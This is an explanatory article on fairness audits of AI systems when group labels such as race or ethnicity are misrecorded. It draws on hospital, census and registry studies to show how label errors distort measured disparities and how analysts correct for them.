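# Auditing AI systems when the group labels in evaluation data are wrong

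## Group labels and what an audit does with them

A fairness audit tests whether an AI system works equally well for different groups of people. An auditor runs the system on past cases with known outcomes, sorts the cases by race, sex, age or another trait, and compares the errors in each group. This requires a group label for every person, and many of these labels are wrong. A clerk may have guessed the person's group, or the form may have had no suitable option. Epidemiologists, who compare disease rates between groups, have the same problem. They call it misclassification and have developed ways to measure and correct for it.

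Many of the examples come from hospitals, because they hold outcomes and demographic records for the same people. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict which emergency visits to a Boston hospital would end in admission. They used 376,211 visits from 2011 to 2019 and kept 30% for testing. One version of the model received no information about race, but it missed 35% of admissions among White patients, 46% among Black patients and 51% among Hispanic patients. An auditor therefore needs race labels even when the model does not use race. When the researchers added race as an input, the model missed 57% of admissions among Black patients and 61% among Hispanic patients, while the share for White patients hardly changed.

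### Error rates as fractions

The table gives four common measures for the version without race. The counts follow from the group sizes and error rates that Licoppe and colleagues report. A visit is "flagged" if the model predicted admission.

| Measure | White visits | Black visits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged, out of all visits | 25,028 / 66,200 = 37.8% | 5,863 / 25,073 = 23.4% |
| False negative rate: not flagged, out of those admitted | 10,169 / 28,798 = 35.3% | 3,306 / 7,113 = 46.5% |
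| False positive rate: flagged, out of those not admitted | 6,399 / 37,402 = 17.1% | 2,056 / 17,960 = 11.4% |
| Positive predictive value: admitted, out of those flagged | 18,629 / 25,028 = 74.4% | 3,807 / 5,863 = 64.9% |

A disparity is the difference between two groups in one of these measures, here 11.2 percentage points for the false negative rate. Some auditors use a ratio instead. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, an audit of heart-disease models, links the measures to common terms in fairness research: "demographic parity" applies to the selection rate, "predictive parity" to the positive predictive value, and "equal opportunity" to the false negative rate.

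A group can be worse off on one measure and better off on another. Black patients in the table have more missed admissions but fewer false alarms, as expected if the model gives them lower scores overall and applies one cut-off to everyone. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 117 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals. No model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for one race than for another, but at the shared cut-off, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

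Error rates also depend on what the model treats as a positive. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black, Hispanic and female patients as healthy more often than others. They measured this as a false positive rate because their models predicted the label "no finding". For a model that predicts a disease, the same mistake is a false negative. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used both conventions and found that a newer model, trained without hand-made disease labels, had wider gaps between demographic groups than board-certified radiologists had on the same images.

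All of these rates share one structure, which Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, write out. For the false negative rate of group *a* it is:

FNR(*a*) = Σ *I* · *Y* · (1 − *Ŷ*) / Σ *I* · *Y*

The sums run over all people. *Y* is 1 if the outcome occurred, *Ŷ* is 1 if the model predicted it, and *I* is 1 if the person belongs to group *a*. *I* appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a clerk records a Black patient as White, and the model fails to predict that patient's admission. The patient is then left out of the numerator and denominator for Black patients and counted in both for White patients. If the model had predicted the admission, the wrong label would change only the denominators. The wrong label therefore changes both groups' rates, by an amount that depends on whether the model predicted the admission.

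### Where the labels come from

The race labels in the Boston emergency data began as free text. Licoppe and colleagues found 33 distinct entries, kept only the first word of each and sorted the results into five groups. They acknowledge that this may have misclassified people, including multiracial patients, and that the database doesn't document in detail how staff collected the entries. Lotfinia and colleagues, using X-rays and records from the same hospital, gave each patient the race that appeared most often across their admissions. A patient whose entries varied could count as Black for one emergency visit and as White throughout the X-ray audit.

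Institutions record race and ethnicity in several different ways. According to the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), some patients fill in a form that a registration clerk then copies, and others answer the clerk's question aloud. Some clerks do not ask, and *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes clerks who assigned race by looking at the patient. In criminal justice records, the agency's own staff often decide which group to record.

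Other datasets copy the label from existing records. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, takes race from Social Security files, and people who applied for a Social Security number between 1935 and 1980 could choose only White, Black or Other. When race is not recorded, analysts may infer it from a person's surname and address, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

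Tests of generative models may involve no real people. An auditor can run a classifier on the faces that an image generator produces and use the classifier's output as the group label. With a language model, the auditor can put a cue in the prompt, such as a name or a turn of phrase, and label the prompt with the group the cue is meant to suggest.

### Measuring how wrong a label is

To check a label, an auditor needs two entries for the same person, the recorded group in the dataset and a reference group that the auditor takes as correct. In the invented example below, all 5,000 patients have a disease, and 1,000 of them are in group B according to the reference. The last two columns show two ways the records might be wrong.

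| Patients with the disease | Number | Recorded in B, if error is nondifferential | Recorded in B, if error is differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| In B, missed by the model | 400 | 280 | 240 |
| In B, found by the model | 600 | 420 | 460 |
| Outside B, missed by the model | 1,200 | 12 | 12 |
| Outside B, found by the model | 2,800 | 28 | 28 |

The label's sensitivity is the share of B's true members whom the records list as members, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. Its specificity is the share of non-members whom the records list as non-members, here 3,960 of 4,000, or 99%. (Medical papers also use "sensitivity" for a different measure, the share of sick patients a model finds.) Klinger and colleagues found similar figures for Black patients when they compared health records with patients' own answers, with a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8%.

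Positive predictive value is the share of people recorded in a group who belong to it, and negative predictive value is the share of people recorded outside it who belong outside. Of the 740 people recorded in B, 700 belong there, a positive predictive value of 95%. Of the 4,260 recorded outside B, 3,960 belong outside, a negative predictive value of 93%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive values change with the size of the group, so outsiders can make up much of a small group's records even when specificity is high. If B had only 100 members among the 5,000 patients, the same 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity would put 70 members and 49 outsiders in the recorded group, and the positive predictive value would fall to 59%.

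With three or more groups, a single pair of rates is not enough, because it matters which wrong group a person is recorded in. Analysts then use a misclassification matrix, a table that gives, for each true group, the probability of being recorded in each group.

Every rate discussed so far is the same in the two right-hand columns. The columns differ in how label error relates to the outcome being compared, which here is whether the model missed the patient. Under nondifferential error, the records label 70% of B's members as B, both among the patients the model missed and among those it found. In the differential column, they label 60% of the missed members as B (240 of 400) and 77% of the found (460 of 600). This could happen if the patients hardest to diagnose were also too ill to answer a clerk's questions. The definitions come from epidemiology, which uses "exposure" in place of "group".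 The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls error nondifferential when its probability is the same for cases and non-cases.

*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* gives a formula for the recorded counts when error is nondifferential. With sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the number of people with a given outcome who are recorded in the group is *s* × (true members with that outcome) + (1 − *t*) × (non-members with that outcome). For the missed patients above, that is 0.70 × 400 + 0.01 × 1,200 = 292.

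Label error in the same records can be nondifferential for one measure and differential for another. If hospital staff correct race entries during long stays, admitted patients will have more accurate labels than patients sent home. The false negative rate is calculated only among admitted patients, and their label accuracy may be unrelated to whether the model flagged them, in which case the error is nondifferential for that measure. The selection rate covers all patients, and most of those the model flags are admitted patients with more accurate labels, so the error is differential for that measure.

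### Missing labels and wrong outcomes

A missing label is a different problem from a wrong one, though the two often occur in the same file. An auditor can count missing labels in a single dataset but needs a second source to detect wrong ones. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their census answers. The health records had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of the patients. Where both sources had an entry, the entries disagreed for 8.0%. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* points out that missing labels can bias results, both when analysts drop the people without labels and when they fill in the gaps.

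Lucas and colleagues tested four models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery. They used the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which flags a model when the ratio of two groups' favourable prediction rates falls outside roughly 0.80 to 1.25. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reports that the models passed for Black compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", which made up under 6% of the cohort. That group may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly or who had not chosen an entry themselves, so it is hard to tell which patients the failure affects.

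Outcome labels can be wrong too, and correcting the group labels will not fix them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used software to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, but nobody had examined its accuracy in different patient groups. They also warn that doctors underdiagnose some groups. The Boston emergency model has the same weakness because its outcome label records whether doctors admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed a bed. If doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home and the model agreed, the audit would score those predictions as correct.

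### Choosing the reference

For race and ethnicity, the usual reference is the person's own answer. *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* (Chow, Senthinathan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 articles and found broad support for self-identification, although 19 of the articles came from the United States. US federal policy has also moved toward self-identification. For people of mixed race, the government's earlier directive called for the category that best matched a person's "recognition in his community" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 1997 revision preferred self-identification. The Office of Management and Budget's *statistical policy directive 15* includes among the revision's principles respect for individual dignity and the view that the categories are not primarily biological or genetic. If a category is largely a matter of social identity,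 the person being categorized is a natural authority on it.

The 2024 revision keeps that order. JD Supra's *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards* (2024) quotes the revision's instructions to use self-report wherever possible, and otherwise an answer from someone who knows the person, a match to existing records, or an observer's best judgement. Federal agencies have until March 2029 to comply, according to the Office of Management and Budget, so data collected under different rules will coexist for years.

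People's answers change, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that 7.2% of those who answered more than one US census between 2000 and 2020 gave non-matching answers. Even between the 2020 census and a similarly worded Census Bureau survey from around the same time, 5.1% did not match. Some mismatches arise because one member of a household answers for everyone in it, and some reflect real change in how people see themselves. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23% of the "Caribbean" and "African" groups in Britain switched category between the 1991 and 2001 censuses.

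Forms also limit what people can say. If a form allows only one tick, someone whose parents are of different races has to pick one. When a form allows more than one, analysts sometimes convert a multiple-race answer into a single race afterwards, using a statistical procedure called race bridging.

The most important objection for audits is that other people don't respond to what someone entered on a form. A triage nurse who treats patients differently by race responds to appearance, accent or name, so an audit of that treatment needs the group the nurse perceives. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* notes that one person could in theory be assigned three different races, one at birth, one in a census and one on a death certificate. Each could accurately record what somebody thought at the time.

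Wastvedt and colleagues call self-report the gold standard, whereas Ouyang and colleagues decline to call even census answers correct. This disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* accepts that no absolute standard for race can exist but argues that an accuracy check must still choose a standard, and it uses parents' reports for children. Sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with the chosen standard, so a label is "wrong" only relative to a stated reference.

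The best reference for a group label depends on the audit's question. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and the National Academies cite a study in which the oximeters' errors were three times as likely for Black as for White hospital patients. Skin pigment interferes with the light, and it varies widely within every racial category. In an audit of the device, a patient's sincere and stable answer about race could still put the patient in the wrong group.

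## How groups are misrecorded, and what linked records reveal

Most datasets record each person's group but have no reference label to check it against. Health statisticians get one by asking patients again, or by linking the records to a census or survey in which the same people reported their own group.

### Asking again and linking records

Between July 2000 and January 2001, interviewers questioned 10,106 patients in 26 randomly selected government hospitals in Western Australia, and researchers compared the answers with the hospitals' records. *The quality of Indigenous identification in administrative health data in Australia* (Thompson, Woods and Katzenellenbogen, 2012) reports that the hospitals had correctly recorded 85.5% of the patients who identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The figure was 93.5% in the remote Kimberley and Pilbara regions and 78.3% in Perth.

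Record linkage reaches far more people than interviews, which are slow and cannot cover people who have died. A linkage centre compares names, birth dates, addresses and hospital numbers across files, and software scores how likely each possible pair of records is to belong to one person. The software accepts pairs above an upper cut-off and rejects those below a lower one, and clerks may review the pairs in between. The matching should not use the group label, since that would favour pairs whose labels already agree.

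In *Accuracy of reporting of Aboriginality on administrative health data collections*, Nelson, Lim and colleagues (2020) linked survey answers from 130,514 recent patients in New South Wales, 5,102 of whom identified as Aboriginal, to hospital and emergency records. They used the survey as the reference because patients filled it in voluntarily at home and knew that the people treating them would not see individual answers. Of the patients who identified as Aboriginal in the survey, 84% were labelled Aboriginal in hospital admission records and 77% in emergency records (the label's sensitivity). In both sets of records, 95% of the patients labelled Aboriginal had identified as Aboriginal in the survey (its positive predictive value). Clerks failed to record Aboriginal patients as Aboriginal much more often than they applied the label to other patients.

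### A finding that depended on the label

In *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records*, Amele, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested how errors in recorded ethnicity affected a comparison between groups. They linked the health records of 3,776,564 people aged 16 or over to their 2011 census answers. The health-record labels came from the best ethnicity information the health service had, a file that Public Health Scotland built during the pandemic using each person's most recent ethnicity code from many health service datasets.

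| Group in the census | People | No entry in health records | Wrong group in health records | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Scottish | 3,265,450 | 30% | 5.1% | 64.9% | 96.1% |
| Chinese | 14,774 | 35% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 92.6% |
| Pakistani | 30,812 | 17% | 14.2% | 68.8% | 93.2% |
| Bangladeshi | 2,057 | 25% | 20.7% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Caribbean or Black | 3,016 | 24% | 49.6% | 26.4% | 34.7% |
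| White Gypsy/Traveller | 2,644 | 27% | 69.1% | 3.9% | 28.3% |

Sensitivity is low even for the White Scottish majority because Amele and colleagues counted a missing entry as a failure to record the group. The share placed in a wrong group was 5.1% for White Scottish people and ranged from 12.5% to 69.1% across the minorities. The health records listed only 364 people as White Gypsy/Travellers, and about 100 of them belonged to that group according to the census.

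Amele and colleagues then compared the groups' risk of severe COVID-19, meaning hospital admission or death, from March 2020 to March 2022. They reported hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event occurs in two groups; a ratio of 1 means no difference. Adjusted for age and sex, the hazard ratio for White Gypsy/Travellers relative to White Scottish people was 1.68 with the census labels (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.74) and 0.73 with the health-record labels (0.10 to 5.15). Both analyses used the same people, all of whom had an entry in the health records, so missing labels cannot explain the change.

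The health records leave the risk uncertain, because their interval runs from a tenth of the majority's risk to five times it, a range that includes the census estimate. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of cases in the smaller group. By the usual approximation, the census interval corresponds to about 16 severe cases among Gypsy/Travellers and the health-record interval to about one. The wrong labels had hidden nearly all of the group's cases. An analyst with only the health records would have seen no sign of a raised risk or of missing cases.

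Hazard ratios for other groups changed in both directions. For Bangladeshi people, the ratio fell from 2.03 (1.20 to 3.44) with census labels to 1.45 (0.75 to 2.78) with health-record labels. For the Caribbean or Black group, it rose from 1.05 (0.60 to 1.85) to 1.86 (1.21 to 2.85), an apparent disparity that the census labels do not support. The higher ratio is based largely on people from other groups, since about two-thirds of those whom the health records placed in the Caribbean or Black group belonged to other groups according to the census.

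Merging the groups into five broad ones hid the problem. The share of White people in a wrong group dropped to 0.3%, and most hazard ratios barely changed. But the 2,644 Gypsy/Travellers were now part of a White group of 3.7 million, which was too large for their risk or the errors in their labels to affect the result.

The census was nine years old when the pandemic began, so some health-record entries may have been more up to date. In England and Wales, 96% of people gave the same ethnicity in 2001 and 2011, though the share was lower in minority groups. Changes of that size could account for some of the mismatches but hardly for 69%.

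### Comparisons in the United States

Two American comparisons show a similar ranking of groups. In *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023) linked hospital discharge records for 727,079 Florida births between 2016 and 2019 with birth certificates, which give the mother's self-reported race and ethnicity. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* compares military health records with questionnaire answers from 6,009 service members, retirees and relatives. The military columns below exclude the relatives.

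| Group | Florida: sensitivity | Florida: positive predictive value | Military: sensitivity | Military: positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.7% | 89.6% | 93% | 96% |
| Black | 91.8% | 95.7% | 90% | 92% |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 91.0% | 80% | 93% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 85.4% | 84% | 95% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 25.2% | 62% | 57% |

Both comparisons exclude people who reported more than one race, so they probably overstate accuracy for groups with many multiracial members. Many American Indian and Alaska Native people (below, "Native people") are multiracial, and even with those people excluded, the group has the least accurate labels. Florida's hospitals were slightly more likely to list a Native mother as Asian or Pacific Islander than as Native.

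In Florida, these errors created an apparent disparity between Native and White mothers. Reid and colleagues compared rates of severe maternal morbidity (life-threatening complications of childbirth). According to the birth certificates, 10 of 805 Native mothers had such complications, the same risk as for White mothers (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.86). With the hospital labels, there were 20 cases among 901 Native mothers, and the risk ratio was 1.77 (1.14 to 2.73). At least half of those 20 cases must have been women from other groups. One passage in the paper calls the hospital-based rate an underestimate, but by the paper's own figures it is an overestimate. For Black mothers, whose group was large and well recorded, the ratio was 1.82 with one set of labels and 1.83 with the other.

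Errors in recording Native people's race more often lead to undercounts of their disease and deaths than to overcounts. Gartner, Maples and colleagues (2023), in *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies*, cite estimates that 18% of Native people are recorded as another race on death certificates, as are more than half in Michigan's cancer case counts.

### Why the errors follow a pattern

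Recording errors differ from group to group, largely because of who supplies the label and what that person can enter. In American data, according to Gartner and colleagues, funeral directors, morticians or physicians usually choose the race on a death certificate, with or without consulting the family, while doctors or laboratories supply it to disease registries. Thompson and colleagues report that some clerks in Australian hospitals avoid asking patients about their group because they fear giving offence. A clerk who does not ask has to guess or leave a default in place, and in most places the most likely guess is the majority group.

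Forms also cause errors. The US military's enrolment form for service members' relatives has no question about race, and the records lack race or ethnicity for about 63% of these relatives. The main race field in the records holds only one entry. Among service members and retirees who described themselves as both White and Black, the records listed 41% as Black, 32% as "Other" and 15% as White. Public hospitals in Western Australia gave "not stated" the same code as "neither Aboriginal nor Torres Strait Islander", so any Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient whose answer was missing was recorded as neither.

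Sometimes a person's group is taken from a record about someone else. The Western Australian midwives' form records the mother's ethnic origin, and statisticians routinely use it as the baby's. Lawrence, Christensen and colleagues (2012), in *Adjusting for under-identification of Aboriginal and/or Torres Strait Islander births*, linked 3,820 children from a household survey to their birth records. All were Aboriginal according to their parents or carers, but only 77% would have been identified as Aboriginal from the midwives' records. In most of the other cases the mother was not Aboriginal, and presumably the father was.

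People also choose when to identify themselves. Someone may expect worse treatment if a hospital knows their group, or see no benefit in disclosing it. *Under-ascertainment of Aboriginality in records of cardiovascular disease* (Briffa, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2010) cites a follow-up of 1,482 people who had identified as Aboriginal in a census. When interviewers asked again days later, 16% said they were not Aboriginal. Hospital staff may also carry an existing computer entry forward from visit to visit, so ten matching records can all come from one mistake.

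The accuracy of group labels also varies between hospitals. Florida requires hospitals to report race in a standard format but lets them decide how to collect it. In half of the 97 hospitals that Reid and colleagues compared, fewer than 74% of Hispanic mothers were recorded as Hispanic, and in a quarter, fewer than 58% were. The statewide figure was 81%. An auditor at one hospital therefore cannot safely use statewide error rates.

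The group members whom records leave out differ from those they include. Briffa and colleagues found that searching patients' older records for any Aboriginal entry raised the count of Aboriginal heart patients by 6% in very remote areas and 39% in metropolitan ones, and by 7% in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 54% in the least disadvantaged. Lawrence and colleagues found that 13.3% of children whose mothers were recorded as Aboriginal in both the survey and the midwives' records had a low birth weight, compared with about 10% of the Aboriginal children whom the midwives' records would have missed. The confidence intervals overlap, but the gap in school absence was clear, at 43 days a year for the first group and about 23 for the second. An error that depends on wealth or place will usually be differential for any outcome that also depends on them.

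Better labels can reduce a measured disparity. Thompson and colleagues describe a study of 7,619 notifications of sexually transmitted and blood-borne infections in Western Australia, 26% of which did not record whether the patient was Aboriginal. Linked records supplied the missing status for 74% of these. Status was missing more often for non-Aboriginal patients, and filling it in lowered the estimated ratio of Aboriginal to non-Aboriginal rates for both chlamydia and syphilis.

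### Rules for combining a person's records

Linking records can correct labels as well as check them, but the linked entries for one person often conflict. Thompson and colleagues describe a group of 993 Aboriginal people from Perth, of whom hospitals had recorded only 40% as Aboriginal at every admission. When entries conflict, an analyst needs a rule for turning them into one label.

The simplest rule for assigning a group from linked records is "ever recorded", which places a person in the group if any record does. A weight-of-evidence rule requires more support. Taylor, Bentley and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced reporting of deaths among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples*, compared the two on all 46,139 deaths registered in New South Wales in 2007, linked to hospital, emergency and birth records. Under their weight-of-evidence rule, anyone whose death was registered as Aboriginal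 kept that label. For everyone else, they counted each hospital stay, emergency visit or birth record as one unit of information. To be classed as Aboriginal, a person with three or more units needed at least two that listed them as Aboriginal, and a person with one or two needed only one.

The death register listed 580 Aboriginal deaths. The weight-of-evidence rule gave 780, or 34.5% more, and the "ever recorded" rule gave 908, or 56.6% more. Briffa and colleagues also found that the count of Aboriginal heart patients in Western Australia depended on the rule. It rose 3.7% above the original count when patients were included if most of their hospital records, or a death record, listed them as Aboriginal, and 20.8% when any record was enough.

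The larger count is not necessarily more accurate, because each extra record is another chance for a clerical error or a false link to put someone in the group who doesn't belong there. Taylor and colleagues report about 4 false links per 1,000. At that rate, about 2,600 of their 648,746 linked records would belong to someone else. Under the "ever recorded" rule, one such record could change the group label on a death.

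Taylor and colleagues had no reference answers for people who had died, so they could not tell how many of the added deaths belonged in the group. Nelson and colleagues could check this for living patients by testing the same kinds of rule against the patient survey. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 records of Aboriginal patients.

| Rule | Hospital: members found | Hospital: outsiders included | Emergency: members found | Emergency: outsiders included |
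|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the original record | 844 | 42 | 774 | 43 |
| Most recent entry | 832 | 49 | 804 | 47 |
| Weight of evidence | 909 | 120 | 880 | 100 |
| Ever recorded | 920 | 145 | 893 | 129 |

In the hospital data, the "ever recorded" rule identified 76 more members than the original entry but also added 103 more non-members. It did better in the emergency data, where the original entries were worse, adding 119 members and about 85 non-members. Nelson and colleagues prefer weight-of-evidence rules, which identify nearly as many members with fewer false additions. However, some of the additions counted as false may be correct. In the survey, 120 people answered that they were not Aboriginal although every linked record listed them as Aboriginal, and the survey could be wrong about some of them.

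The emergency columns also show that a count can be nearly right even when the list behind it is wrong. The weight-of-evidence rule places 980 records in the group, close to the true 1,000, but 100 of those belong to people outside the group, and the records of 120 members are missing. A health department planning services may need only the count, but an auditor compares outcomes for the people on the list, so the two errors don't cancel out.

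No rule can identify a group member if none of their records lists them as one. Of the 5,102 Aboriginal people in the survey, 838, or 16%, had no linked record that listed them as Aboriginal. Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of such a hidden group by capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two incomplete lists. Thompson and colleagues describe a study that applied it to births in New South Wales and estimated that 17,312 babies had Aboriginal mothers, while the two databases identified 11,349 and 9,181. The method cannot show which people were missed, and it assumes that absence from one list does not make absence from the other more likely. That assumption is doubtful if some mothers prefer not to identify themselves as Aboriginal anywhere.

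Linkage also corrects some people's labels more than others'. Someone with a long illness has many hospital records, and each is another chance to find the right group. In the data of Taylor and colleagues, the weight-of-evidence rule raised the number of cancer deaths counted as Aboriginal by 47%, and the number of deaths from external causes such as accidents by 30%. They could not tell whether this uneven correction removed an existing bias or added a new one. The same doubt would apply to a hospital model audited with linked labels, because the sickest patients would have the most accurate labels.

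### Correction factors

When analysts have only totals, they can multiply a recorded count by a correction factor, the true number of members divided by the recorded number. The factor equals the label's positive predictive value (the share of recorded labels that are correct) divided by its sensitivity (the share of true members who are recorded). Nelson and colleagues found a predictive value of 94.7% and a sensitivity of 77.4% for the Aboriginal label in emergency records. At those rates, 947 of 1,000 records with the label are correct. Those 947 are 77.4% of the records that should carry the label, so the true total is 947 / 0.774, or about 1,224, and the factor is 1.22.

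Analysts who leave out the predictive value will overcorrect. In the Western Australian interviews, the sensitivity of 85.5% alone would imply a factor of 1.17, but the factor published for the state was 1.09. Counting patients wrongly recorded as members of the group would lower the factor, as would giving more weight to remote regions, where records were better. According to Thompson and colleagues, a national agency reduced the factor to 1.06 a year later without explaining why. In 2010, a newer check of 966 patients led to a factor of 1.03. A factor describes one set of records at one time, and even a current one can be rough. *Ten Americas*, a study of US life expectancy, calls its own correction for race on death certificates "necessarily somewhat crude".

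A correction factor also has the weaknesses of the rule used to derive it. Briffa and colleagues counted 714 deaths listed as Aboriginal in death records and 975 listed as Aboriginal in either death or hospital records. They concluded that death records understate Aboriginal deaths by 26.8%, which implies a factor of 975 / 714, or 1.37. Both figures are correct only if all 975 people were Aboriginal.

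The main limitation for an audit is that multiplying a group's counts by a single correction factor cannot change its error rate. Suppose a model missed a disease in 160 of the 400 recorded group members who had it, and the correct factor is 1.25. The corrected figures are 200 of 500, so the false negative rate is still 40%. The calculation assumes that the model misses the disease at the same rate in unrecorded members, and the auditor needs to find out whether it does.

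Lawrence and colleagues avoided that assumption by using the linked survey to model how the chance of being missed varied with remoteness, the mother's age and family circumstances. They then estimated the probability that each birth record was an Aboriginal child's and added up the probabilities. This raised the estimated number of Aboriginal births by about 25% and lowered the proportion with low birth weight, because the missed children were healthier on average than those already counted. They warn that the probabilities are not accurate enough to identify individual children and should not be used to study individual-level links between Aboriginal status and outcomes.

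### Matching numerators to denominators

Death rates can also be wrong because the deaths and the population come from different sources. The deaths come from certificates that a funeral director may have completed, and the population comes from a census in which people answered for themselves. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year in a group of 100,000. If certificates list another race for 18% of the dead, the recorded rate is 8.2 per 1,000 instead of 10, even if every census answer is right.

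Linking records changes the count of Aboriginal deaths but not the estimate of the Aboriginal population. Taylor and colleagues divided each of their three death counts by the same expected number, about 292, calculated from national death rates and the official population estimate. Aboriginal mortality was 2.0 times the expected level with the register's labels, 2.7 times with the weight-of-evidence rule and 3.1 times with the "ever recorded" rule. Someone a hospital once listed as Aboriginal may not have answered that way in a census, so an inclusive rule can count deaths of people who were not included in the population estimate, which makes the ratio too high.

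The remedy is to take both figures from the same source, with the same definition of the group. Even then, results from different sources are hard to compare. Petrović-van der Deen, Gibb and colleagues (2024) used New Zealand's national collection of linked data to compare disease rates in Māori and European people. The rate ratio ranged from 2.88 to 3.21 for lung cancer and from 1.70 to 1.87 for cardiovascular disease, depending on the source of the ethnicity data and the population they included. Two studies with different ratios could therefore seem to show a change over time when only the labels had changed.

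Most model audits take the numerator and denominator of a false negative rate from one file, which avoids a mismatch in how the two record group membership. An auditor can create that mismatch by checking group labels only for the patients the model missed, or by dividing complaints from one database by user numbers from another.

### What most studies do, and where it fails

Record linkage is the standard way to correct misrecorded groups. Gartner and colleagues reviewed 97 studies that tried to correct the misrecording of Indigenous people, and 84 (87%) used linkage. Of the 76 American studies that linked records, 71 used the patient register of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to members of federally recognised tribes. Llaneza, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity*, found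 a similar pattern in cancer research, where 45 of the 55 articles that discussed misrecording had linked their data to records from the Service or tribal clinics.

The Indian Health Service register is a poor list of Native people. The Service cares for more than 2.5 million people, while the 2010 census counted 5.2 million Native people. The register largely leaves out members of tribes recognised only by a state, as well as many Native people who live in cities. It also includes some people who are not Native, such as patients' relatives and women pregnant with a Native father's child. Treating a match as proof of race also confuses race with citizenship of a tribal nation. *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People* describes a study of smoking in Olmsted County, Minnesota, which has no Indian Health Service clinic. Misclassification became "an unexpected hurdle"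 for the study, and the researchers had to reconcile race entries from several other sources.

The rules applied after a match can introduce their own bias. Under one protocol that Gartner and colleagues describe, a patient listed in the register is reclassified as Native if their first recorded race is White, but keeps the original label if it is Black. The corrected group therefore includes people with Native and White ancestry but excludes people with Native and Black ancestry.

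About half of the American studies analyzed only counties on or near tribal lands, where labels are more accurate. This reduces the error but leaves out Native people who live elsewhere. Recorded death and disease rates are generally higher in the included counties than outside them, so the restricted results may be accurate for the people they cover but not for Native people as a whole.

Some researchers have worked with the communities concerned to get more accurate group labels. In North Carolina, a team worked with seven tribes recognised by the state but not the federal government to link their membership rolls to the state cancer registry. The registry had recorded nearly 18% of the Native patients as another race. Correcting the labels raised the recorded rates among Native people by 41% for prostate cancer and 10% for lung cancer, so no single correction factor would have been right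 for both diseases, even within one registry.

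## How label errors change a measured disparity

When group labels are wrong, each recorded group includes people from the other, so its measured error rate is a blend of the two true rates. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, blending pulls the measured rates together and makes the disparity look smaller than it is. Epidemiologists call this bias toward the null. It doesn't always occur, though many treat it as a general rule, and an auditor who relies on it can get the size of a disparity wrong, or even its direction.

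### Two groups and nondifferential error

Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease, 1,000 in group B and 9,000 in group A. A model misses 30% of patients in B and 10% in A, a disparity of 20 percentage points. The label for B has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The error is nondifferential, meaning these figures are the same for the patients the model missed and those it found.

| Sick patients | Missed | Found | Total | Share missed |
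|---|---|---|---|---|
| In B, recorded in B | 210 | 490 | 700 | 30% |
| In A, recorded in B | 18 | 162 | 180 | 10% |
| All recorded in B | 228 | 652 | 880 | 25.91% |
| In A, recorded in A | 882 | 7,938 | 8,820 | 10% |
| In B, recorded in A | 90 | 210 | 300 | 30% |
| All recorded in A | 972 | 8,148 | 9,120 | 10.66% |

The measured disparity is 15.3 points. To get a general formula, let *m*(B) and *m*(A) be the true false negative rates, and let PPV and NPV be the label's positive and negative predictive values. Under nondifferential error, the members of B who appear in the recorded group are typical of B as far as the model's misses go, and the outsiders are typical of A. Each measured rate is therefore a weighted average:

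measured rate for B = PPV × *m*(B) + (1 − PPV) × *m*(A)

measured rate for A = NPV × *m*(A) + (1 − NPV) × *m*(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true difference

In the example, PPV is 700 / 880, or 0.795, and NPV is 8,820 / 9,120, or 0.967. The multiplier is 0.763, so a true disparity of 20 points is measured as 15.3. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) derived the same result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, a paper on training fair models with unreliable labels. They write the multiplier as 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of people in each recorded group who belong to the other group.

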